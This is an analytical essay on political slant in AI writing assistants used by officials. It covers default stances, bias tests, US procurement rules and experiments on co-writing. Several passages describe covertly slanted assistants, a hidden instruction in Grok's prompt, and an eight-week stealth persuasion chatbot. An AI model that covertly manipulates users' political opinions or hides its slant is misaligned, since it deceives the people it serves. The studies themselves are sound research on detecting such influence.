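| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 | 1.48 | 1.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
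| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

No model had a clear default against any proposition. The researchers warn that this may partly reflect how the propositions were worded, and their results suggest the effect was large. They give a request for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as an example of a neutral prompt, but most people would read it as asking for the case in favour. Apart from Grok, the models on average supported introducing a third legal gender, but they also supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act and deporting foreigners immediately for minor offences, a combination that no Swedish party's programme would explain. The models often seem to have argued for whatever the prompt proposed. A press officer who asks "why we should have an aviation tax" may consider the request neutral and get an argument in favour.

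Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model received the same prompts. To calculate a model's position on a proposition, the researchers gave each reply a score from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against), left out refusals and took the average. On a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 replies only in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against:

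(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also much more supportive of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, at +1.22 against −0.03. So two offices that send the same request to different models could get opposite drafts. Offices that choose among Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral could also share a slant without knowing it, because those four models had similar profiles.

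A model's distance from a party is the gap between their positions, averaged over the 97 questionnaire propositions. For example, the Social Democrats strongly opposed a third legal gender (−2), so Grok is 1.54 away from them on that proposition. Over all 97, the Social Democrats were numerically the closest of the eight parliamentary parties to all six models, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates.

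Those rankings are weak evidence of party bias. Eight parties make 28 pairs to compare for each model, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average. The researchers used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to fall below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, the next below 0.05/27, and so on. After this correction, no difference between parties was significant for any model.

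The correction does not show that the models are impartial. Grok's average distance was 1.92 from the Left Party and 1.49 from the Social Democrats, and even that gap failed the test, so a modest slant would have gone undetected. The measure also favours cautious parties. A model that wrote neutrally about everything would score 0 throughout and be closest to the party that most often answered "agree" or "disagree" instead of "completely agree" or "completely disagree", whatever its politics.

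Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the replies, and the researchers have not yet finished checking a sample of its labels by hand. By those labels, the models usually followed explicit instructions. Averaged over the propositions, they argued in favour when told to in 83% to 93% of replies, and against when told to in 97% to 99%. An office that states its position will therefore usually get a draft that supports it, although the model still determines how the draft frames the issue and what it leaves out.

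### A slant in the Congressional Record?

Decker looked for slant in texts that members of Congress had actually submitted. Within both parties, the AI-written texts scored as more socially progressive than the others, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. The difference remained after he accounted for each member's own ideology.

Claude's ideology scores correlated well with a standard measure based on members' votes, so Claude can probably tell a conservative member from a liberal one. But it might still score two versions of the same tribute differently if a model wrote one and an aide wrote the other. Decker found that AI speeches were wordier, used "we" more than "I" and made fewer specific references. An inclusive tone may look progressive even when the text proposes nothing. To measure how much of the gap comes from style, researchers could ask a model to rewrite human tributes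 without changing their content, then score both versions.

A further problem is that ceremonial texts are heavily over-represented in the AI group, because offices use models far more for tributes than for floor speeches. An office might let a model draft its congratulations to a community group but write its speech on border security by hand. Accounting for the member's ideology doesn't solve this, because the same office decides which texts to delegate. A commenter from the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI adoption in legislatures, added that House staff had described filters in their Copilot assistant that occasionally block "political" outputs. If so, the filters would push AI drafting further towards safe subjects.

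Decker found a smaller effect in bills, but it seemed to come from resolutions, many of which honour people or express opinions, rather than from substantive legislation. He is fairly confident that he was picking up both the AI companies' "woker" writing style and the offices' choice of which texts to delegate. That seems right. The 30% is a difference between two groups of texts, so it doesn't measure how far a model moved anyone's position.

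### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Developers now test for political bias themselves. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as requests for the Democratic and Republican cases on healthcare, and checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. In November 2025 it ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

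Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that asked for political balance, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked.

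OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with each of 100 topics asked about in five ways, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 graded the replies for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, language that inflamed or dismissed the user's view, and unjustified refusals. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier ones, and that emotionally charged liberal questions biased replies the most. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is of little use to a minister's office because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics.

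The results above are about a year old, but Anthropic was still reporting on political bias in June 2026, in the system card (a technical report on a model's testing) for Claude Sonnet 5.

These tests might not catch the default in the aviation tax draft. A model that helps supporters and opponents equally well scores highly on Anthropic's test but could still write in favour of the tax whenever nobody specifies a side. OpenAI's test includes neutral questions, but answering a question is a different task from drafting a statement. An office would learn more about its tool's defaults by sending it fifty vague requests like those its staff write.

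### Rival definitions of neutrality

The tests disagree partly because neutrality has several reasonable meanings. A neutral model might give both sides equal space in every text. It might argue for either side equally well on request, stay out of politics, or report the evidence accurately even when that helps one side. Bruinsma and colleagues, citing Fisher and colleagues, note that such meanings can be incompatible and that removing all political judgement is not feasible and may not be desirable.

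A draft in favour of the aviation tax might include a paragraph on its drawbacks. Anthropic treats acknowledging opposing views as a sign of balance and measures how often models do it. Röttger and colleagues count the same paragraph as a distortion if the user asked only for the case in favour. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only when the user has not asked for it. It also counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, even though refusing to write about the tax would keep a model out of politics.

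Accuracy and equal space can also conflict. If good evidence shows that an aviation tax would cut emissions, a draft that gives equal space to the claim that it would not is misleading. But evidence alone cannot settle whether the cut is worth the cost to rural passengers, because that is a question of values.

Neutrality poses a further problem for officials, because people elect politicians to take sides. If the cabinet approved a tax last week, a draft that gave equal space to arguments for and against it would satisfy several definitions of neutrality but misrepresent the minister's position.

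### The American purchasing rules

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, nonetheless requires federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order bans manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), but it names no right-wing dogma.

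The White House budget office turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but omits "such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. That wording clearly covers a hidden instruction like the one in Grok's prompt. It is less clear how it applies to an unintended slant, although under the same principle models also "shall be neutral".

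The memo's disclosure rules are more practical. Agencies must ask every vendor for documents such as an acceptable use policy and for a way to report biased outputs. They can also ask for system prompts, bias test results and details of any changes a reseller made. An agency could use these to find out where a default came from, whatever it thinks of the order's politics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The memo applies to executive agencies, so it does not govern the tools Congress buys for its members.

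Putting the principles into contracts proved harder. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, included them in a draft clause in March 2026. A revised draft still required models to be "developed and monitored" in line with them, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, and its coalition partners argued that undefined standards of neutrality could make models less accurate and let an administration pressure developers to make models fit its politics.

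The GSA dropped most of this language from the version it issued in late September. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October and also covers AI features in document and productivity tools, where many officials encounter AI models.

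Critics welcomed the change with reservations. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the label to reject vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause still left some room to coerce a vendor, though less than the drafts had. The vagueness is a weakness because a sentence about protecting rural communities from an aviation tax could count as ideological content under one administration and ordinary caution under the next.

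The principles still apply outside the GSA's clause. On 20 October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to Harper.

The GSA's clause also requires a contractor to report any change that materially increases bias in a model's output within seven calendar days. Grok's episode in May 2025 lasted only hours. An agency could have published a week of altered drafts before the contractor had to tell it about the change.

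## Does writing with a model change what people say and think?

A model's drafting defaults can change the text, so that a minister with no view on rural airports ends up promising to protect them. They can also change the writer's opinion, so that she finishes the draft believing that rural airports need protection. Either can happen without the other. A minister can deliver a promise she doesn't believe in, and an aide can delete every sentence the model suggests and still be partly persuaded.

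Researchers test separately whether the text has changed and whether the writers' attitudes have shifted. They have independent readers or another model identify the position the text takes, and they survey the writers afterwards about their own views.

### An assistant that takes a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of both effects in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested text whenever they paused, much as in Gmail, and could accept it one word at a time.

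The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. For about half of the assisted writers, the researchers secretly prompted it to explain why social media was good, and for the rest, why it was bad. GPT-3 tended to switch sides when a writer argued firmly for the opposite view, so the researchers also inserted a reminder just before the writer's latest sentence. With the reminder, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested took the intended side.

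A separate group of 500 judges then labelled the sentences in the finished posts. People who wrote alone argued that social media was good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The positive assistant made favourable sentences 2.04 times as likely, and the critical assistant had a similar effect on unfavourable ones. Given the statistical method, the 2.04 is probably an odds ratio, which would mean the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%.

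The writers' opinions shifted less than their text did. In the survey, 35% of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) with the positive assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, while the text shifted by about 0.5. A randomly chosen user of the positive assistant would have a more favourable opinion than a randomly chosen unassisted writer about 56% of the time, and would have written a more favourable post about 64% of the time.

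The two assistants pushed people in opposite directions, so simply having an assistant cannot explain the results. Haste explains only part of the change in the text. The change was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side.

A weakness is that the researchers asked about people's original opinions only after the task, because they worried that people asked beforehand would stick to their answers. Even these recollections leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations, so some writers may not have known that their opinion had changed. Few noticed the slant either. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them, and 30% of those whose assistant disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

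### Writing compared with reading

The writers might have been persuaded by the arguments the assistant supplied. Several of the same researchers tested this explanation in two further experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

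*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion on testing in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

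Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure". The average would shift by half a point if every second person moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a weak "yes".

The assistant also changed opinions more than the list did, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect. But some of the gap may come from differences in attention rather than from the act of writing, because people can skim a list they see once, whereas a suggestion appears at the cursor every time they stop to think.

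In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, which the 2023 study had not done. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. When one participant began an answer on the death penalty with "In my view", the model added that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution bans cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who wrote with the model moved towards the positions in its suggestions, while those of people who wrote alone did not.

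About three-quarters of the assisted writers called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the early warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Williams-Ceci also wondered whether a warning has to appear beside the suggestion to work. An office policy that tells staff to watch for slanted AI drafts is probably no more effective than a warning given just before the task.

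Dolan writes that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions, a widely reported detail that rests on weaker evidence than the main result. Williams-Ceci said that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which may mean only that the average still shifted when those participants were included. People who ignore every suggestion may also have had different views from the start, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would not be a randomised comparison. Seeing suggestions may still be enough to change someone's mind.

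### How suggestions displace a writer's own plan

The experiments show that opinions changed but show little about what happened while people wrote. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write with a slanted assistant like the one in the 2023 study. An interviewer then watched a replay of each session with the writer, stopping at each suggestion to ask what the writer had been thinking.

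Most of the writers began as people usually do, by searching their memories. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another of a wife who had lost friends over politics. When they paused to work out a sentence, the assistant suggested one within a second or two. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. The writer had gone from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this?"

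The second question is easier to answer, and many people accepted a sentence if it was well written and did not contradict them. One person who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted a series of criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and then began pressing the tab key to accept suggestions before reading to the end.

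Writers then made the accepted text their own by shortening it, swapping in their usual words and adding examples from their lives. One deleted "overall" from the assistant's claim that "overall, social media is good for society", which changed the emphasis but kept the claim. The same person accepted the assistant's sentence about connecting people around the world and then explained from personal experience why it was true. Some people who disliked a suggestion wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

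Writers generally felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. But they could not consider ideas the assistant never offered, and a minister has the same problem when a draft leaves something out.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions from 2023. Assisted writers took about 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. That figure would have been 72 seconds for the people who wrote alone if suggestions had appeared whenever they paused. Assisted writers therefore seem to have spent around 40 extra seconds reading and judging the model's sentences.

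If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, the odds that the topic appeared in the post were 3.97 times as high. Counting only text the writers typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continues what the writer has begun, so someone already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Users of the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and users of the positive one wrote more about global connections.

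Jakesch, Bhat and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech worked on all three studies, and two of the studies use the same sessions, so they are less persuasive than three independent studies would be. Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. This seems sensible given the interviews, because suggestions have less to interrupt once a writer has finished planning, but none of the three studies tested it.

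### Self-persuasion

Long before language models, psychologists found that people tend to come to believe what they are led to argue. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a dull task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students who had lied for $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that the task had not been so bad.

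Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shifts among assisted writers. Take the case of an aide who has no strong view on an aviation tax and has just accepted several sentences in favour of it. Under the first explanation, cognitive dissonance, she adjusts her opinion to fit what she has written. This is also the usual explanation for the $1 students. Under the second, self-perception, she infers her opinion from her own behaviour, much as an observer would, and supposes that she supports the tax because she wrote in favour of it. The third, biased scanning, involves only memory. She has spent ten minutes on arguments for the tax, so they come to mind first when someone asks for her view.

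The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Williams-Ceci said the team had not designed them to. The best evidence for self-persuasion of any kind is that writing with the assistant changed people's opinions more than reading its arguments did. Jakesch and colleagues add that posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas new arguments should persuade a writer gradually. This is weaker evidence, because the assistant suggested slanted sentences from the start, so the posts would have favoured its side early on however the writers' opinions changed.

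If people who accepted no suggestions really did shift as much as the others, self-persuasion would not fully explain their shift, because they hadn't written any of the model's words. Biased scanning would explain it best, since it requires only that people think about the arguments.

The right safeguard depends on which explanation is correct. If memory is responsible, an aide could list the arguments against the tax before giving an opinion on it. If dissonance is responsible, it matters more whether she felt free to choose. An aide whose minister ordered a speech in favour has an outside reason for writing every sentence, as the students paid $20 had for what they said, but an aide exploring the issue with a writing assistant has no such reason. Bhat and colleagues point out that self-persuasion works best on people who feel in control, and the writers in their study said they did.

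### Assistants that nobody has slanted

In these experiments the researchers told the assistant which side to take. Ordinary models have slants too, but they are rarely so one-sided. Two studies from 2026 examined how using ordinary models affected the text people wrote.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people had the model write little or none of their essay, and the other 27, the heavy users, had it write at least about 40%. The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral.

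The study's best-known finding is that the share of neutral essays was nearly 70% higher (68.9%) among the 27 heavy users than among the 45 people who had no model. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unassisted essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. It does not mean that 70% of writers gave up their position, although the paper's introduction can be read that way.

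It is also a poor estimate of the model's effect. The study assigned access to the model at random, but the 27 heavy users chose to use it that much. Someone with no opinion about money and happiness has more reason to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the model-written essays fail to convey what their users thought. That may be true, but the rise in neutral essays cannot show it, because the questionnaire had no scale for opinions about money and happiness before or after the task. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

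The same researchers also tested a more cautious use of models, revising finished work. They took 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had revised it. They gave the original essays to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) with various instructions, and in most comparisons included the expert's comments.

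The researchers compared meanings using a program that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two lists roughly measures how far a revision moved from the draft. The students' revisions moved a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction, which the researchers interpret as towards support for self-driving cars.

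Meaning changed even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's version said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which kept the conclusion but reversed the reason for it. A judge who asked for a grammar check could get back a ruling with the same kind of mistake, and it would be easy to miss because the new sentence would be grammatical.

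The averages are less alarming than the example. When the models received only the essay and a request to correct its grammar, the average distances were 0.010 to 0.013 on one version of the measure. They were about three times as large for Gemini and GPT-5 mini when the expert's comments were included. The expert had asked for better claims and evidence, which could explain changes beyond grammar. Even a perfect grammar correction would change the numbers slightly. The results for "minimal" edits are harder to interpret because that prompt told the models to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length. The study shows that a model asked to correct grammar can reverse a claim, but the distances do not measure how often this happens.

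Paul Röttger, who led the IssueBench study of models' default stances, also led an experiment closer to how an office works. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,501 British adults about political propositions. Each writer rated a proposition from 0 to 100, listed reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from one of those three inputs, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

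In 77% of cases the writers changed nothing. They preferred the model's paragraph to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases said it expressed their opinion better.

More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing a model had written some of them. On a 100-point scale, they rated the writers of the model's paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. They also found these paragraphs much more informative and a little less angry. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their stance look more extreme.

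Across 20 such scales, readers' impressions changed almost as much when the model had received the bullet points (an average of 10.2 points) as when it had received only the writer's rating (10.5). The change fell to about 5 or 6 points only when the model worked from a full paragraph. An official who supplies four bullet points has chosen the main arguments, but the draft may still misrepresent how strongly the official holds them.

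In a follow-up, Röttger and colleagues warned writers about how AI might distort their text, but here too the warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the model's version. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not clearly help either. A program that chose the least exaggerated of several drafts cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers then preferred the model's text less often. They liked sounding clear and confident, and readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme.

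The two studies seem to disagree, since one found more neutral essays and the other found more extreme ones. This is probably because the models in Röttger's study always received some statement of the writer's position, while people writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without stating one. A model may therefore exaggerate the writer's position when it is stated and blur it when it isn't. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would mean that an office with a settled policy should check its drafts for overstatement, and an office without one should check for vagueness.

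The evidence for attitude shifts comes from assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted. It shows that an assistant can change its user's opinion, but neither study measured whether an ordinary one does.

### How long does a shift last?

Participants in the writing experiments were surveyed soon after the task, and Dolan reports that the 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects. A shift that disappears by the next morning would matter much less than one that lasts until a vote. The best available evidence on how long these shifts last comes from conversations with chatbots.

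*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which British adults discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to persuade them. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. If the half-point shift among assisted writers faded at the same rate, about a fifth of a point would be left after a month. The comparison is loose because the participants in the persuasion experiments spent an average of nine minutes in open debate with the model.

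*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) found much less influence in everyday use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued with a randomly chosen group of them against their position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, raising the subject only where it fitted naturally into the conversation.

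Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about basic income moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The main obstacle was that only 60% of the covert group ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features that steered everyone towards economic topics. If the other 40% were unaffected, the average shift among those who saw a mention was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.6), which is still small. A passing mention seems to shift opinion much less than a sustained argument does.

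This result is consistent with the writing experiments. A chatbot can't easily bring up basic income while someone plans a holiday, but a person who asks for a speech about an aviation tax has already raised the subject. The result does count against broad claims about whole populations. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of an election. The experiments don't show that a writing assistant's effect lasts until election day or that it changes votes, and both would have to be true for it to change an outcome.

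Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test before the main one. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.10. The effect of a single session with a slanted writing assistant may fade similarly. An aide who drafts with the same assistant every day might be influenced again each time, but these experiments did not test that.

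### From volunteers to officials

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, and most wrote for a small payment. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for about six minutes' work. Unlike officials, the participants would not face public questions about what they wrote.

The findings about text apply fairly well to officials. An official who approves a draft is accountable for its content, so a model that changes the text can cause problems even if it changes nobody's mind. Officials might check drafts more carefully than volunteers do, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people with more at stake may edit more. But a professional reputation is an imperfect safeguard, judging by a third dataset from Abdulhai and colleagues.

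Researchers examined about 18,000 expert reviews of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The conference banned reviewers from using AI to write their reviews, and senior colleagues could see the reviewers' names, but the detector company Pangram attributed 21% of all the conference's reviews to models. The researchers selected papers that had one review by a person and one by a model. The models' reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for those written by people. The paper's abstract calls this a full point, but the difference is 0.3. The models' reviews also commented more on whether others could reproduce the research and less on whether the paper was clear.

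Reviewers resemble officials more than paid volunteers do, because their judgements affect other people's careers. The comparison still can't show that models changed those judgements, because reviewers in a hurry may be both more generous and more likely to use a model.

The findings about opinions apply less well to officials. If a minister campaigned for an aviation tax, her colleagues would notice a speech that abandoned it. Jakesch and colleagues chose their topic because few people have entrenched views on it. Firm views are not complete protection, since the later experiments found shifts on issues including the death penalty. Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion worked about equally well on people with strong and weak initial views, but the overall effect was so small that a real difference between the two groups would have been hard to detect.

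Officials also have to speak on many issues where they have no firm view. A legislator may have held the same position on abortion for thirty years but never have thought about energy consumer advocates until the morning of the debate. On a bill like that, the legislator is much like the volunteers. A party line would stop the model from changing the legislator's vote, but the model could still influence which arguments the legislator finds convincing.

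If an aide writes with the model and gives the official a finished draft, only the aide sees the model's suggestions. The official is more like the participants who read a list of arguments, whose opinions shifted less than those of participants who wrote with the assistant. The aide's opinion may still matter, because aides also brief officials and recommend decisions. None of these experiments tested whether the opinion of the person who drafted a text influenced the person who delivered it.

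Delivering the text could have its own effect. Festinger and Carlsmith's students told another person something they did not believe, rather than writing it in an essay. An official does something similar when reading out an unfamiliar speech and then defending it in interviews. Party loyalty might work like the $20 payment, by giving the official a reason other than belief for saying the words. An official who felt free to choose the words might be more likely to come to believe them, but this would be equally true of a speech written by a human speechwriter.

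## Does a model's draft create duties that a speechwriter's does not?

Officials delivered other people's words long before language models existed. If a minister may read out a speech an aide wrote, it isn't obvious why she should have extra duties when a model wrote it.

### The case for treating them alike

Ghostwriting is about as old as democratic politics. *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity* (Knapp and Hulbert, 2017) traces it to Athens in the fifth century BC, where Lysias wrote speeches for people to deliver in court. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton drafted George Washington's Farewell Address, and law clerks draft many of the US Supreme Court's opinions. Modern officials speak so often that they could hardly manage without help. Abraham Lincoln gave an average of 16 speeches a year as president, while Barack Obama gave 411 in his first year.

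Audiences know that prominent people have speechwriters, and the speaker approves the text. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) reports a survey of 20 speechwriters, including some who wrote for European prime ministers. They worked on the principle that the speaker owns the speech. One said that nobody should deliver a speech they do not entirely endorse, and that if they do endorse it, "there is no deception". On this view, approval makes the words the official's own, and if that was enough when Hamilton wrote the draft, it should be enough when a model does. The official is what Goffman calls the principal in both cases, and has the same duties.

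The best-known objection to speechwriting comes from Ernest Bormann's "Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches" (1961), which Knapp and Hulbert quote at length. Bormann argued that voters use speeches to judge a candidate's character and abilities, so a speech deceives them if one aide supplies the humour and another the sharp intellect, and the candidate has neither. He also pointed out that people who condemn students for handing in ghostwritten papers accept ghostwritten speeches from governors and presidents.

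Most of the speechwriters in the survey rejected this argument, and one called it "stupid". They have an obvious interest in the matter, and Świątczak-Wasilewska found them through professional conferences. Their better reply is that a good speechwriter portrays the speaker's real character, which the ancient Greeks called ethopoeia. But human ghostwriters sometimes invent traits for their subjects. In Boston University's *The hidden process behind many genuine celebrities*, a ghostwriter's subject asks whether she has a sense of humour, and the ghostwriter replies that she has "the one I gave you".

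Bormann's objection applies equally to a human speechwriter and a model, so even if he was right, it doesn't follow that a model creates new duties. That would require a relevant difference between the two.

### Questioning and dismissing the drafter

An official can ask a speechwriter where a figure came from, and can dismiss one who keeps getting figures wrong, so the speechwriter has a reason to check the draft before the official sees it. Speechwriters can also object. Their American professional association expects them, in its code of ethics, to speak "truth to power". Knapp and Hulbert quote a former speechwriter to South Korea's President Syngman Rhee who said he would resign rather than write against his basic convictions.

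The public benefits from this only indirectly, because speechwriters usually stay anonymous. When the American congressman Ron Paul ran for president in 2012, newspapers again reported on racist passages in newsletters published under his name two decades earlier. His spokesman said that Paul had not written, edited or authorised them, and that he took responsibility only "for not paying closer attention". Paul said he did not know who had written them, so voters could not question the author.

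A human drafter therefore helps accountability mainly inside the office, where somebody knows how the draft came about. An official can also ask a model why it included a paragraph, but its answer is newly generated text that may give a plausible reason instead of the real one. She can switch to another product, but the threat of losing one customer doesn't make a model check its next draft more carefully. Somebody in the office has to do the checking that a speechwriter would have done to protect a career. An aide who types the prompts and vouches for the result fills the speechwriter's role, provided the aide understands that this is the job.

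### Deciding what to say

Talking through a draft can help an official work out what she thinks. Ted Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter, recalled listening to the arguments presented to the president, hearing him reach a conclusion, and then walking a few steps to his own office to write it up. A speechwriter for a Swedish prime minister told Świątczak-Wasilewska that he knew what his boss wanted to say "after hours and hours of dialogue".

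Many officials have never worked closely with their speechwriters. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites research that White House speechwriters since Lyndon Johnson's presidency have often had little contact with the president or policy discussions. Knapp and Hulbert describe a chief executive who read out a speech she had not seen before, on her industry's ethical issues, because the speechwriter had finished late. In 1920 Warren Harding stopped partway through a campaign speech to tell the audience that he hadn't written it and that "I don't believe what I just said".

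An official can also spend an hour arguing with a model, and may learn a lot from it. The two differ most when the official puts in very little. A speechwriter who hears only "aviation tax" has to ask which side the minister is on or risk guessing wrong. A model can return 300 words immediately, so the minister may reach the lectern without having to decide. In the interviews described earlier, people who wrote with an assistant stopped asking what they thought and started asking whether they agreed with its suggestions. An official who uses a model may therefore need to settle her position separately, for example by writing it down before anyone types a prompt.

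### Invented facts

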